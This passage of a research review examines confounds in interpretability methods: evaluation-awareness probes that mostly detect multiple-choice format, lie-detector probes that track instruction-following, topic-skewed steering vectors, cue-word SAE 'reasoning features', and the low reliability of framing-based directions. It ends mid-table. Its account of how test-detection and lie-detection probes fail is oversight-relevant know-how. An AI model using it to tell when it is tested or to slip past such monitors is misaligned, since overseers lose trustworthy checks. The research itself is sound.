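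Two checks make the format explanation more convincing. When DeepSeek rewrote the same requests in a formal, academic tone but left them as free text, the probe labelled about 0% of them as evaluation, so neither the tone nor machine rewriting explains the result. Devbunova also noticed that some multiple-choice rewrites had accidentally included an answer. The probe flagged only 55 to 70% of the rewrites before these answers were removed, so including them had made the effect look smaller.

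The 94.5% figure may not really be an error rate. The label "deployment" records where a request came from, but someone who saw only the rewritten version, with its four lettered options, might well guess that it came from a test, and a model might reasonably guess the same. The experiment establishes that the probe responds to format, but it can't rule out that the model has a broader sense of being tested, and Devbunova does not claim otherwise.

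The conversational test items are a weaker part of the design. Each is a single opening line without the question that made it a test, and Devbunova calls these items an approximation. Such a line may not suggest an evaluation at all, so a score of 0% may be reasonable.

Devbunova takes the probe trained on all four groups as a hopeful sign that the activations contain a usable signal for context, which the standard dataset fails to isolate. That may be right, but the probe may instead have learned to tell ShareGPT material from everything else. A flat boundary can divide four tight clusters into any two pairs unless their centres lie in one plane, and in 4,096 dimensions they almost never do. The probe's test prompts came from a random split of the same sources, and the conversational items were shorter than the rest, which gave it another cue. Neither probe flagged any of 920 prompts from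 two safety benchmarks, AdvBench and HarmBench. Those prompts exist only for testing, so a general detector of tests should have caught some of them.

The study covers one model and only linear probes. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues, 2026) used the same dataset on many more models, but scored the models' own judgements of whether a prompt was a test. On ordinary chat transcripts, Gemma-2-9B-Instruct had an AUROC of 0.676 and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct 0.644. On the four-group dataset, their scores fell to 0.508 and 0.491 because the models judged almost everything in benchmark format to be a test. The best of 32 runs reached 0.622. So, at least under these labels, the models' answers depend on format, as the probes do.

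### When counting words is enough

The yes-or-no contrast set that Nguyen and colleagues preferred has the same format in both halves, so Devbunova's criticism doesn't apply to it directly. But they scored it on prompts that do differ in format, the 400 items of *stages_oversight*, which is part of a public dataset on models' knowledge of their own situation. The testing items are synthetic multiple-choice questions, while the deployment items are real requests from users.

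*A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (Noël, 2026) mainly examines the effect of rewording, but it also tests how easy these items are to tell apart. A bag-of-words classifier, which counts words and ignores their order, separated held-out items with an AUROC of 0.993. With scrambled labels it scored 0.515. Words like "choice", "choices" and "would" pointed to testing, while "write", "message" and "me" pointed to deployment. Length alone reached 0.595, close to the figure Nguyen and colleagues had reported. Their baselines had therefore ruled out two crude cues but missed vocabulary, which separates the items almost perfectly.

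Any direction related to format or source will do well on these items, so a high score is weak evidence of anything more abstract. The word counter's score doesn't prove that their probe relied on vocabulary. As Noël points out, the word counter was trained on the labels of these items and the probe was not, so the two scores aren't directly comparable.

Noël then measured how well a meaningless direction does. Archit Manek had released directions for four Qwen2.5 models, each an average of differences over 204 questions answered in two opposite ways. Noël kept the questions and flipped the sign of each difference at random, which produces a content-free direction:

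$$d = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} s_i\,(a_i - b_i), \qquad s_i \in \{-1, +1\}$$

Here $a_i$ and $b_i$ are the activations for the two answers to question $i$. These directions reached between 70% and 116% of the published scores, depending on the model and the prompt layout. The score was the AUROC's largest distance from 0.5, in either direction, at any layer, so there were dozens of chances for a meaningless direction to line up with the difference in format. Nguyen and colleagues tested their random directions at a single layer, which may be why those directions scored only 0.517.

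The problem extends beyond evaluation awareness. The word counter again reached an AUROC of 0.993 when separating harmful from harmless instructions in a dataset widely used to study refusal. Length alone reached 0.799 on the same dataset.

These findings also complicate the best evidence that probes track the concept of evaluation. Nayan and colleagues trained a probe on *stages_oversight* and then had a language model reword the held-out items. Gemma-2-9B-Instruct's accuracy in identifying tests fell from 57.5% to 33.8%, but the probe's AUROC stayed at 0.98 or above. They concluded that rewording makes the model's answers less accurate but leaves its internal representation of evaluation intact. But the reworded questions were still multiple-choice, so a probe that detected that format would have scored just as well.

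*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) builds its direction from a cleaner contrast set of 16 pairs, matched in style, length and topic, that differ only in wording that suggests a test or a real user. This removes format as a confound in building the direction, although the direction may still favour explicit words such as "benchmark". The test data are user chats and established benchmarks, so format could still confound the test results.

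### Lie detectors that follow instructions

The relation between a prompt and its answer can also be a confound. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026), von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues suspected that probes for lying often detect disobedience. If a user asks for a fact and the model states a falsehood, the answer is both untrue and a failure to do as asked, so a probe trained on such examples could be detecting either.

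One test separates truth from instruction-following. The model gets a sum, say 7 + 6, and an instruction to answer in square brackets. The correct answer appears as "(13)", which breaks the instruction, and the wrong one as "[11]", which follows it. On Llama 3.3 70B, eight of nine existing probes ranked the true answers below the false ones, with AUROCs from 0.03 to 0.39. A probe that had learned nothing would score 0.5, so a score of 0.03 means that the probe was reliably tracking something other than truth. The ninth probe scored 0.956 on this test but 0.000 on another, in which the model plays a character with a false belief, because its scores are usually reversed.

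von Klinski and colleagues used a remedy similar to Devbunova's. They added training questions with an instruction to answer incorrectly, so that the false answer was the one that followed the instruction. The new probe scored 1.000 on all three of their tests for confounds, as expected, since they designed the training data with those confounds in mind. A more telling test used role-play with characters such as a flat-earther, where both the true and the false answer followed the instruction to play the character. The new probe scored 0.976, while one existing probe scored 0.328, down from 0.901 when the true answers followed a neutral prompt. Removing known confounds still doesn't guarantee that none are left. On Gemma 4, that existing probe passed the three tests for confounds almost perfectly but scored 0.171 on the role-play.

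### A topic planted on purpose

Topic is harder to notice than format because examples of a concept naturally tend to be about certain topics. In *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering*, Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues (2026) deliberately skewed the topics in a dataset to see how much harm this would do. They took ten concepts from AxBench, a steering benchmark whose concepts include dog training and islands, and grouped the example instructions into five topics. They built two datasets of equal size, one with the natural mix of topics and one with about 90% of its examples from a single topic.

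For each concept in each dataset, they computed a steering vector by subtracting the average activation over all concepts from the average for that concept. A language model scored the steered text from 0 to 2 on each of three criteria, which were whether it contained the concept, whether it was relevant to the instruction, and whether it was fluent. The reported score is the harmonic mean of the three, so a low score on any one lowers it sharply.

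The score was 0.565 with the natural mix and 0.306 with the skewed one. The cosine between the steering vector and the topic direction was 0.849 (1 would mean that they pointed the same way), so about 72% of the vector's squared length (0.849²) lay along the topic. When the researchers removed that part, the score rose to 0.583, slightly above the result for the natural mix. So the skewed examples did contain the concept, and the topic part of the vector had been lowering the score.

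This repair only works if the confound is already known. Xenos and colleagues propose a method that doesn't need topic labels. It keeps the directions along which examples of the target concept vary more than examples of the other concepts. The method scored 0.543 on the skewed data. It would presumably miss a confound found only in the target's examples.

A skew of 90% is extreme, and the experiment doesn't show how common such skews are in published work. The damage was also easy to see here because the judge checked for the concept, which was different from the planted topic.

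### Why the easier property wins

Linear methods use only the prompts and how they are grouped, not the name of the concept. A difference of means combines every property that differs between the two groups, so the one that differs most dominates the result, even if that property is format or topic. Training a probe on the same prompts doesn't avoid this problem.

Suppose the concept moves the positive examples to $+a$ and the negative ones to $-a$ along one axis, and a confound moves them to $+b$ and $-b$ along another. With little other variation, the positive examples are near $(a, b)$ and the negative ones near $(-a, -b)$. A maximum-margin probe, which puts the boundary as far as possible from the nearest examples, then has the same direction as the difference of means, $(a, b)$, because that direction gives a margin of $\sqrt{a^2+b^2}$, while the concept axis alone would give only $a$.

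Now take a new example that has the concept but not the confound, at $(a, -b)$. Its score along that direction is

$$\frac{(a,-b)\cdot(a,b)}{\sqrt{a^2+b^2}} = \frac{a^2-b^2}{\sqrt{a^2+b^2}}$$

This is negative whenever $b$ is larger than $a$, which is why the formality direction usually ranked informal emails above formal text messages. Many of the failures above look like this. When the concept and the confound disagree, the probe often does worse than chance.

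A maximum-margin probe can use a confound even when the concept alone separates the training examples perfectly. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022) proved this in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, under conditions that favour the probe, with the concept and the confound in separate coordinates. The confound only has to match the labels among the examples closest to the boundary. Those examples set the margin, so tilting the probe's direction slightly towards the confound moves them away from the boundary and widens the margin. Logistic regression on separable data reaches the same solution if it runs long enough without a penalty on its weights.

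The confound is often stronger than the concept, and a result in *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) may help explain why. A small network learned to report two properties of its input, one a simple linear function of the input and the other a complicated nonlinear one. Although the network got both right on every test example, the easy property accounted for over 50% of the variation in activations in the last layer before the output, and the hard one for about 5%. This is partly because networks learn simple properties first, and the properties they learn first account for more of the variation. A hard property can also have several different internal encodings, which spread it over more dimensions.

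Lampinen and colleagues report similar biases in transformers, the kind of network behind language models. Whether a prompt has four lettered options is probably an easy property, and whether someone is testing the model is probably a hard one, although nobody has measured this pair in the same way. The small network also relied fully on the property that took up 5% of the variation. So if a probe finds only the format, that is no reason to think the model lacks the concept or doesn't use it.

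A probe can identify a concept with better-than-chance accuracy even if none of its training examples contain that concept. Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025) showed this in *Probing the Probes* with ResNet50, an image classifier. They trained a probe for each of 148 kinds of object, such as cars and horses, and collected images that the probe wrongly classified as containing the object. They then trained a new probe for each object, with these false positives as its positive examples. The new probe for "car" was trained only on images without cars. On held-out images, the new probes averaged 74% accuracy, against 81% for the ordinary probes and 50% for guessing.

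The average cosine between the two kinds of direction was 0.62, higher than the 0.44 between the directions for "sink" and "toilet". Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues conclude that much of an ordinary probe's accuracy comes from spurious correlations. The two figures probably don't support so strong a conclusion, because the new probe's positive examples were the original probe's mistakes. The new probe would therefore have shared some of the original's direction whatever that direction represented. The generated images are more direct evidence. Those made to match the "car" direction contained road and vegetation, which became much fainter after the researchers subtracted the part of the direction shared with its false-positive counterpart.

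## Do "reasoning features" respond to reasoning or to a few telltale words?

A single word can be a confound. Models trained to reason, such as DeepSeek-R1, write a long chain of thought before they answer, and they use words like "wait", "maybe" and "alternatively" far more often than textbook solutions do. An SAE unit that fires on "wait" will therefore separate chains of thought from most other text, even if it has nothing to do with reasoning.

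### The original claims

Galichin, Dontsov and colleagues (2026), in *I Have Covered All the Bases Here*, used such words to find their units. They compared DeepSeek-R1's chains of thought with reference solutions to the same problems and picked ten words that were much more common in the chains of thought and seemed to signal reasoning. They then trained an SAE with 65,536 units on layer 19 of a smaller reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Llama-8B. They scored each unit by how much of its activity fell within a few tokens of the ten words, and penalised units that responded to only some of them. Finally, they read examples for the top 200 units and kept 46 that seemed to represent uncertainty, exploration or reflection.

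Galichin and colleagues steered with each of the 46 units on MATH-500, a set of 500 maths problems, and nine raised accuracy by at least half a percentage point. They tested these nine, and one that shortened the chains of thought, on two more benchmarks. The best result on AIME 2024, a set of 30 competition problems, was 66.7%, up from 53.3% without steering. On GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, accuracy rose from 50% to at most 54%. One unit lengthened the chains of thought on MATH-500 by 20.5%. The researchers concluded that these units are causally linked to reasoning.

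The gains on MATH-500 are partly circular, because the researchers chose units that did well on that benchmark. The other two benchmarks don't have this problem, and steering six of the seven units reported in detail improved scores on both. But the largest gain on AIME was four extra problems, and every unit was compared with the same unsteered score. If that score was low by chance, all the gains would look larger than they were.

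In *Feature Extraction and Steering for Enhanced Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) used a contrast set in which both halves are reasoning. They had GPT-4.1 write out the solutions to 100 maths problems twice, once in words and once in symbols, and ranked units by how differently they fired on the two versions. This was meant to screen out units for things such as commas, which fire equally on both. But it selects units that distinguish words from symbols, and one of their examples is a unit for "numeric expressions and mathematical components".

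Steering with the chosen units raised one model's accuracy on 300 grade-school problems from 82.67% to 85.67%, a gain of nine problems. Li and colleagues had used the same 300 problems to look for good units and settings, so some of that gain may be luck. The model's accuracy also rose from 78.6% to 83.4% on the dataset that had supplied the 100 problems.

Chen, Plaat and van Stein made a more direct comparison in *How Does Chain of Thought Think?*, running two small Pythia models on maths problems with and without a prompt to reason step by step. They then copied the activations of some units from the runs with the prompt into the runs without it to see whether the answer became more likely.

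### Three inserted tokens are often enough

Ma and colleagues tested whether units selected by contrast respond to reasoning itself. Each of their contrast sets had 1,000 reasoning texts and 1,000 ordinary web texts, all at most 64 tokens long. The reasoning texts came from either s1K-1.1, a collection of hard maths problems with worked solutions, or General Inquiry, which covers many subjects. The researchers ranked the units by Cohen's d and usually kept the top 100. They repeated this in 22 configurations, which varied the model, the layer, the reasoning dataset and, in two cases, the ranking method.

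They then tested whether a few words could set the units off:

1. For each unit, they found the tokens on which it fired most strongly, on average, in the reasoning texts.
2. They inserted a few of these tokens into 500 web texts in eight different ways, such as putting three at the start, scattering them, or swapping them for random words. Some versions used two- or three-token sequences.
3. They calculated Cohen's d between the unit's strength with and without the insertions, and kept the largest of the eight values.

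A unit counted as "token-driven" if its d was at least 0.8, "partially" token-driven if it was 0.5 to 0.8, and "weakly" token-driven if it was 0.2 to 0.5. All other units counted as context-dependent. The table shows how many of 100 units fell into each class for four configurations, and the average over the 14 main configurations.

| Configuration | Token-driven | Partially | Weakly | Context-dependent |
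|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B, layer 27, s1K | 66 | 9 | 14 | 11 |
| Gemma-3-12B, layer 22, s1K | 23 | 6 | 16 | 55 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Llama-8B, layer 19, s1K | 46 | 12 | 19 | 23 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Llama-8B, layer 19, General Inquiry | 25 | 14 | 20 | 41 |
| Average of the 14 main configurations | 44 | 12 | 18 | 26 |

In the main configurations, 45% to 90% of the units responded to inserted tokens alone, including those with weak effects. Between 23% and 66% showed a large effect. In Gemma-2-2B, a smaller and older model outside the main set, only 1% or 2% did.

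Taking the best of eight methods makes it easier for a unit to count as token-driven, but probably not because of chance. With 500 texts in each group, the standard error of d is at most about 0.06, so even the 0.2 threshold is more than three standard errors from zero.

A significant response to inserted tokens can still be much weaker than the response to real reasoning. For Gemma-3-12B at layer 22, Ma and colleagues report a median strength of 26 on web text, 69 with insertions and 144 on reasoning text, so by this measure the insertions closed only about a third of the gap. The averages were 417, 550 and 558, which suggest that the insertions closed nearly all of it, but a few very active units dominate those averages. This configuration also has the most context-dependent units, and the gap may be smaller elsewhere.

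The top units also differ greatly between datasets, which is a simpler sign that they don't track reasoning in general. In each of the six Gemma-3 configurations, only 11 to 32 units were in the top 100 for both s1K and General Inquiry. The two datasets may involve different kinds of reasoning, but a unit that tracked reasoning in general should be in the top 100 for both.

### A search for counterexamples

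Some units did not respond to inserted tokens. Ma and colleagues took up to 20 of these from each main configuration, 248 in total, and used Gemini 3 Pro, a Google model, to look for evidence that they were not reasoning features. They gave Gemini the tokens most associated with each unit's activation and some of the reasoning passages on which the unit fired most strongly. Gemini then generated a guess at what the unit detected and wrote two kinds of counterexample.

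A text without reasoning counted as a false positive if the unit fired on it at more than half the maximum strength it had reached on the original passages. A paraphrase of one of those passages counted as a false negative if the unit fired on it at less than a twentieth of that maximum. Gemini wrote five candidates of each kind per round, for up to ten rounds, and stopped once three of each had met these thresholds. It then judged whether the unit was a genuine reasoning feature, which the researchers defined as one that fires on reasoning, even when it is reworded, but not on other text that contains the same phrases.

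None of the 248 units passed, nor did any of the 126 tested in the other configurations. One unit in Gemma-3-4B had fired on a passage that began by looking at the numbers in a problem about Jane, who has seven stickers and gives four away. Gemini labelled the unit a detector of first-person narration with words like "first" and "effectively". The unit fired on a text about stocking an office break room that used those words, but not on a version of the sticker problem that explained the subtraction without them.

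The result of zero out of 248 is weaker evidence than it looks, because a search that can keep trying will eventually find enough false positives to fail almost any detector. A unit that wrongly fires on 5% of texts without reasoning would have a 46% chance of producing the three required false positives in 50 random attempts, and Gemini's attempts were aimed at the unit's weak points. Ma and colleagues did not run the search on units with uncontroversial names, such as a unit for a particular city, so nobody knows how many of those would pass.

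The speed of the search is better evidence. Ma and colleagues report the number of search rounds for 153 units, and 75% of them needed at most two. For those units, at least three in ten attempts of each kind worked. If a unit had a 5% error rate, ten random attempts would produce at least three false positives only about 1% of the time. These units therefore seem to depend heavily on wording, although targeted attempts cannot measure how often a unit makes errors on ordinary text.

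### Why a sparsity penalty could favour the cue

Ma and colleagues also prove a theorem that suggests why SAEs might pick up cue words more easily than reasoning. They treat an activation as the sum of a cue and the rest of the reasoning. The cue has size $a$ and always lies along one direction. The rest has a typical total size of $b$, spread evenly over $k-1$ other directions, because the same argument can take many forms. They assume the SAE already has one unit for each direction, so the only obstacle is the penalty that keeps most units at zero.

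With a standard penalty of weight $\lambda$, the best solution reduces the size of every strength by $\lambda/2$ and sets it to zero if it was smaller than that. The cue keeps a strength of $a - \lambda/2$. The reasoning is divided among so many directions that each one has a typical size of only $b/\sqrt{k-1}$, and most of them disappear. If $z_2, \dots, z_k$ are the strengths of the reasoning units, then

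$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{i=2}^{k} z_i^2\right] \le b^2\,\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi}}\;\frac{e^{-u^2/2}}{u}, \qquad u = \frac{\lambda\sqrt{k-1}}{2b}$$

For example, let $a = b = 1$ and $\lambda = 0.4$, with 100 reasoning directions. The cue's strength falls from 1 to 0.8, so it keeps 64% of its squared size. Each reasoning direction has a typical size of 0.1, which is below the cut-off of 0.2, and by the formula all of them together keep at most 5.4% of their squared size. With 400 directions, that limit is below 0.01%.

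This depends on the reasoning being spread thinly over all 100 directions. If a given step used only four of them, each would have a size of 0.5, and 36% of the squared size would survive. SAEs are built on the hope that concepts use only a few directions at a time. The theorem shows that an SAE can lose reasoning while keeping the cue, but whether real reasoning is spread so thinly is an empirical question. Ma and colleagues present the theorem as motivation for the experiments.

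### How far the critique reaches

The experiments tested different units from the earlier studies, so they do not directly refute them. For DeepSeek-R1-Llama-8B, Ma and colleagues used the SAE that Galichin and colleagues had trained, but they ranked its units against web text and did not report separate results for the 46 units in the original claim. Those 46 might do even worse on token insertion, because Galichin and colleagues found them by looking near ten specific words.

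But another experiment by Galichin and colleagues is hard to explain if the units only detect words. They trained SAEs on Llama-3.1-8B, the reasoning model's base model, and looked for directions close to those of the 46 units (a cosine of at least 0.7). They found none when the base model read ordinary text, and matches for only 4% of the units when it read chains of thought. When the reasoning model read chains of thought, 51% or 60% of the units had a match, depending on the order of the training stages.

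If the units only detected words like "wait", they should also have appeared in the base model once its SAE had seen enough chains of thought. They may therefore reflect something that the model learned in its reasoning training. But Galichin and colleagues acknowledge that this training may instead have rotated the directions for the same words, in which case cosine similarity would miss the match.

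Cues and reasoning are also hard to separate. After a model writes "wait", it often checks its work, so a unit that makes it write "wait" might improve its answers even if the unit represents only the word. *Controllable LLM Reasoning via Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering* (2026) makes use of this. It keeps only the units that make keywords for a reasoning strategy more likely, which eliminates over 99% of the SAE's units, and ranks the rest by how well they control the strategy. Using them to redirect a model from a wrong path raised accuracy by seven percentage points. Ma and colleagues accept that cues and reasoning go together and that such units can be useful, but they object to calling them "reasoning features".

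They also steered with three units themselves, on Gemma-3-12B, at one layer and one strength:

| Steering | AIME 2024 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26.7% | 37.9% |
| Unit 578 | 26.7% | 33.3% |
| Unit 1053 | 20.0% | 13.6% |
| Unit 0 | 10.0% | 20.2% |

The paper's abstract calls these changes minimal, which is true only of unit 578. Steering the other two units brought GPQA scores below the 25% expected from guessing on four-option questions, so it had probably disrupted the model's output. Galichin and colleagues had tried a range of strengths before settling on one. Testing a single strength that was too high for two of the three units gives little evidence about whether weaker steering would have helped.

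The design has three more limits. A text of 64 tokens, or about 50 words, can hold a step or two of an argument but rarely a mistake and its correction. The models were also reading existing text, and a unit that matters when a model solves a problem might not activate when the model reads someone else's solution. Finally, the tests covered only single units. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that reasoning could be spread over many units, or that one unit could respond to both a cue and some aspect of reasoning. For the units they tested, though, a name like "phrases common in written-out reasoning" fits the evidence better than "reasoning".

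### SAEs trained on whole passages

If token-by-token SAEs favour cue words, one remedy is to train SAEs on longer stretches of text. *Step-Level Sparse Autoencoder for Reasoning Process Interpretation* (2026) encodes a whole reasoning step at a time. The decoder can use the earlier steps when it reconstructs the current one, so the units only need to encode the information that the current step adds.

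Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Token Scale*, worked with ordinary text and tested their units for the weakness that Ma and colleagues had described. They trained SAEs on Qwen3.5-9B-Base using passages of 32 to 512 tokens. Their Mean-Chunk SAE encodes the average of a passage's activations. In a 128-token passage, a single "wait" contributes only 1/128 of that average, while a property present throughout the passage keeps its full size. Averaging therefore also preserves surface features that run through the whole passage, such as a formal style. The team compared the Mean-Chunk SAE with two SAEs that encode one token at a time, BatchTopK and Temporal, trained on the same text with the same number of units.

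The tests covered five kinds of reasoning, one of which was backtracking, meaning that someone revises an earlier choice after meeting an obstacle. DeepSeek V4 Pro wrote 500 passages for each kind, with instructions to vary the cue words so that none of them gave the answer away. Wang and colleagues used 400 to find the best unit in each SAE and kept 100 for testing. They set each unit's detection threshold so that it fired on at most 5% of 208 ordinary documents, and then fixed both the unit and the threshold. For each of the 100 test passages, DeepSeek wrote two new ones:

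- The cue-free passage keeps the kind of reasoning and the broad topic but removes the cue words. A story in which travellers find a road blocked and turn back to try another contains backtracking without "wait".
- The cue-only passage keeps the topic and the cue words but removes the reasoning, as when someone asks a visitor to wait by the entrance.

The Mean-Chunk unit detected 66% of the cue-free backtracking passages, while the units from both token-level SAEs detected under 5%. The threshold allowed false alarms on up to 5% of ordinary documents, so the token-level units probably flagged backtracking no more often than ordinary text. With 100 passages, the standard error of the 66% figure is about 5 points, so chance can't explain the gap.

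The results are less dramatic when all five kinds of reasoning are included. Wang and colleagues average the share of cue-free passages that a unit fires on and the share of cue-only passages that it doesn't fire on, so a unit that never fired would score 50%. BatchTopK scored 46.6% and Temporal 25.9%, which means that Temporal's units usually followed the cue words. Three versions of another passage-level SAE, which reconstructs the passage and predicts its neighbour, scored between 59.2% and 64.0%, better than never firing but far from reliable.

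The comparison also favours the passage-level SAEs. The cue-free passages leave out the words on which the BatchTopK and Temporal units had fired, and the cue-only passages include them. DeepSeek had no such list for the Mean-Chunk unit. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this and defend it on practical grounds, since people searching for examples of reasoning need to find the ones without obvious cue words.

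The scoring might also have affected the results, because a token-level unit has hundreds of chances per document to fire by accident and so needs a higher threshold. Wang and colleagues checked this by averaging the token-level units' strengths over 128-token passages and resetting the thresholds. The share of the original backtracking passages that BatchTopK's unit found then fell by 31 percentage points, and the share of cue-only passages it ignored rose by 24 points. Temporal's results changed by less than five points. The same kind of scoring therefore did not make the token-level units better at finding backtracking.

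Wang and colleagues define planning, one of the five kinds of reasoning, as organising actions towards a goal. Some of Gemini's false positives in the earlier search, such as instructions for packing china or crossing a mountain pass, might well meet that definition. A few of the 248 units may therefore have failed because of how Ma and colleagues separated reasoning from non-reasoning. A narrower name such as "backtracking" is easier to test, because people can agree on which passages contain it. The Mean-Chunk unit has passed a test built around other units' cue words, but no one has yet tested it with an adversarial search for its own.

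## How much does the result change when the prompts are reworded?

To find a direction for evaluation awareness, a researcher has to write prompts that suggest the model is being tested. These prompts can be worded in many ways, and a published score usually comes from one of them. If the direction represents evaluation awareness, rewording the prompts should give roughly the same direction and score.

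A small change to the prompts can show that a probe doesn't detect what it is meant to detect. *Probing is not enough*, a forum post that audits three probes, describes one for a model's awareness of monitoring. Removing a single tag from the prompts lowered the probe's AUROC from 1.00 to 0.50. Removing a random stretch of text of the same length made little difference, so the probe had been detecting the tag.

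Usually no single word accounts for the whole result, so measuring how much the wording matters takes a larger experiment. Noël, whose word counter easily separated the *stages_oversight* items, ran such an experiment.

### Thirty-six versions of one direction

Noël wrote six framings that present a task as part of an evaluation and six deployment framings that present it as ordinary use. One evaluation framing tells the model that human supervisors are watching the session for unusual behaviour. Others involve a benchmark, a leaderboard or a certification. The deployment framings include a private chat, requests from an app, and an agent partway through a job. Noël put each framing around the same task text and paired every evaluation framing with every deployment framing. This gives 36 contrast sets, and so 36 difference-of-means directions for each model.

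Noël scored each direction on the *stages_oversight* items, again by the AUROC's largest distance from 0.5 at any layer. Earlier studies had reported trends with model size, so Noël mainly tested whether larger models score higher. The primary design used four Qwen2.5 models, from 0.5 to 7 billion parameters.

The correlation between the score and the logarithm of model size ran from −0.988 to +0.939. It was positive for 21 framing pairs and negative for 15. These three pairs share the evaluation framing about human supervisors and differ only in the deployment framing:

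| Deployment framing | 0.5B | 1.5B | 3B | 7B | Correlation with size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent partway through a job | 0.170 | 0.176 | 0.189 | 0.217 | +0.94 |
| Requests from an app | 0.158 | 0.170 | 0.247 | 0.130 | −0.02 |
| Private everyday chat | 0.242 | 0.187 | 0.186 | 0.188 | −0.82 |

Someone who had tried only one pair would have reported that evaluation awareness grows with size if they had used the first pair, or that it shrinks if they had used the third.

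A correlation over four points is very noisy, so the mixed signs are weak evidence on their own. Each of the six evaluation framings gave positive trends with some deployment framings and negative trends with others, but this would happen 83% of the time if every sign were a coin flip. Noël got better evidence by splitting the scoring items in half at random, 20 times, and calculating each pair's slope on each half. The two sets of slopes correlated at 0.776, or 0.874 after correcting for the smaller number of items, so a pair's slope depends much more on the framings than on the particular items. However, both halves used the same four models, and the same pair might well give a different trend on four others.

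Noël also reports mistakenly setting a threshold for this check after seeing the result. An early version required the signs of the slopes to agree in 75% of cases, but they agreed in 70%. Noël then switched to a criterion that the data passed, later recognised the mistake, and went back to relying on the slope correlation alone.

Two published studies report trends with opposite signs. Both correlations fall within Noël's range, but this is only weak support because the range covers nearly every possible correlation.

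The directions also changed with the framing. Two directions built from the same framing pair, but on separate halves of the task texts, had a cosine similarity of 0.9995. Directions from different pairs had a cosine similarity of 0.37, which is an angle of about 68 degrees.

The first of these figures is high partly because the same task text appears on both sides of each contrast set, so the subtraction removes most of it and leaves the difference between two fixed framings. The direction from a single task text has a cosine similarity of 0.9925 with the full direction. On another group's contrast set, where the items differ in wording, the direction from a single item has a cosine similarity of only 0.138 with the full one.

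Noël also found that about 27% of the variance of the directions is common to all 36, 40% is specific to the evaluation framing and 32% to the deployment framing. If the directions are about equally long, two that share their evaluation framing should have a cosine of about 0.67, and two with no framing in common should have a cosine of about 0.27. These shares also imply the average of 0.37 over all pairs.

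A cosine of 0.27 is low, but random directions in a space this large would have a cosine near 0. The component the directions share could represent evaluation itself, or something shallower that all the framings have in common. A cosine well below 1 might also be reasonable, because a supervised session and a leaderboard are different situations that a model could usefully represent differently. Each framing has only one wording, so the design can't separate the effect of the wording from the effect of the situation it describes.

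### How much of the score belongs to the model?

Noël borrows a solution from educational testing, which has long had a version of this problem. Generalizability theory, which Lee Cronbach and colleagues set out in 1972, is used to estimate how much of a score's variance comes from the thing measured and how much comes from the way of measuring it.

Brennan's *An NCME Instructional Module on Generalizability Theory* (1992) uses an invented example in which people write essays and raters mark them. The variance between people is 0.25. Some people do well on one essay question and badly on another, which adds 0.15. Raters disagree about which people are better, which adds 0.04, and another 0.12 is left over. Some questions are also harder for everyone, but this doesn't affect the ranking of people.

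The reliability of a ranking is the variance between people divided by the sum of that variance and the error variance. With one question and one rater, it is 0.25/0.56, or 0.45. If the school can manage six markings per person, having six raters mark one essay would raise the reliability to 0.59, while having one rater mark six different essays would raise it to 0.75, because extra raters can't compensate for a question that happens to suit some people.

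In Noël's version, models take the place of people, framing pairs take the place of essay questions, and blocks of scoring items take the place of raters. With $k$ framing pairs and $n$ item blocks, the reliability is

$$E\rho^2(k,n)=\frac{\sigma_m^2}{\sigma_m^2+\dfrac{\sigma_{mf}^2}{k}+\dfrac{\sigma_{mi}^2}{n}+\dfrac{\sigma_{res}^2}{kn}}$$

Here $\sigma_m^2$ is the variance between models, $\sigma_{mf}^2$ measures how much the differences between models change from one framing pair to another, $\sigma_{mi}^2$ does the same for item blocks, and $\sigma_{res}^2$ is the remaining variance. A value of 1 means repeating the study with new framings and items would rank the models the same way, and 0.80 is the conventional standard.

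Take some round numbers: 1 for the models, 8 for models and framings, 1 for models and items, and 2 for the remainder.

| Framing pairs | Item blocks | Calculation | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 / (1 + 8 + 1 + 2) | 0.08 |
| 1 | 10 | 1 / (1 + 8 + 0.1 + 0.2) | 0.11 |
| 10 | 1 | 1 / (1 + 0.8 + 1 + 0.2) | 0.33 |
| 10 | 10 | 1 / (1 + 0.8 + 0.1 + 0.02) | 0.52 |

Ten times as many items barely help, because the 8 stays where it is. Ten times as many framings quadruple the reliability.

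Differences between the four Qwen2.5 models accounted for only 0.8% of the variance in the score, and the reliability with one framing pair and one block of items was 0.018. The interaction between models and framings was 13.4 times as large as the one between models and items. Reliability would rise only to 0.021 with one framing pair and unlimited items, but would reach 0.541 with unlimited framings and the design's four item blocks. The raw rankings also changed with the framing. The smallest model ranked first under 11 of the 36 framing pairs, and the largest under 14.

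Noël estimates that about nine framing pairs would be enough to reach a reliability of 0.80, but this generously assumes that the models really differ as much as their published scores do. Those scores span 0.102, while the models' averages over all 36 framing pairs span only 0.023. With the measured differences and four item blocks, no number of framings reaches 0.80. More items would remove that ceiling, but nearly 190 framing pairs would still be needed. Even with unlimited items, a single framing pair has a reliability of 0.021, which means that the error from framings is about 47 times the variance between models. Reaching 0.80 requires averaging over enough pairs to reduce that error to a quarter of the variance.

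Even the figure of nine is calculated as if the 36 pairs were independent, but they come from only twelve texts. If the analysis accounts for the crossed design, the required number of evaluation framings is 56.

Language models that grade text show the same pattern in a milder form. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026) had models rate how appropriate language learners' replies were. Repeated runs of one model with one prompt had a reliability coefficient of 0.91 to 0.94. When the choice of prompt and model was also counted as a source of error, the coefficient for a single configuration was 0.74, so checking only repeated runs would have made the scores look more dependable than they were. Spreading the ratings over several prompts and models improved reliability the most, while adding runs improved it the least.

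### Four models are not many

The main weakness of Noël's study is that the headline figures come from four models in one family. Noël later repeated the design on six Qwen3 models and four OLMo-2 models, the latter from a different developer. For this comparison, Noël recalculated the Qwen2.5 reliability the same way as the others, so it differs slightly from the 0.018 above.

| Family | Models | Range of correlations | Positive | Model's share of variance | Reliability |
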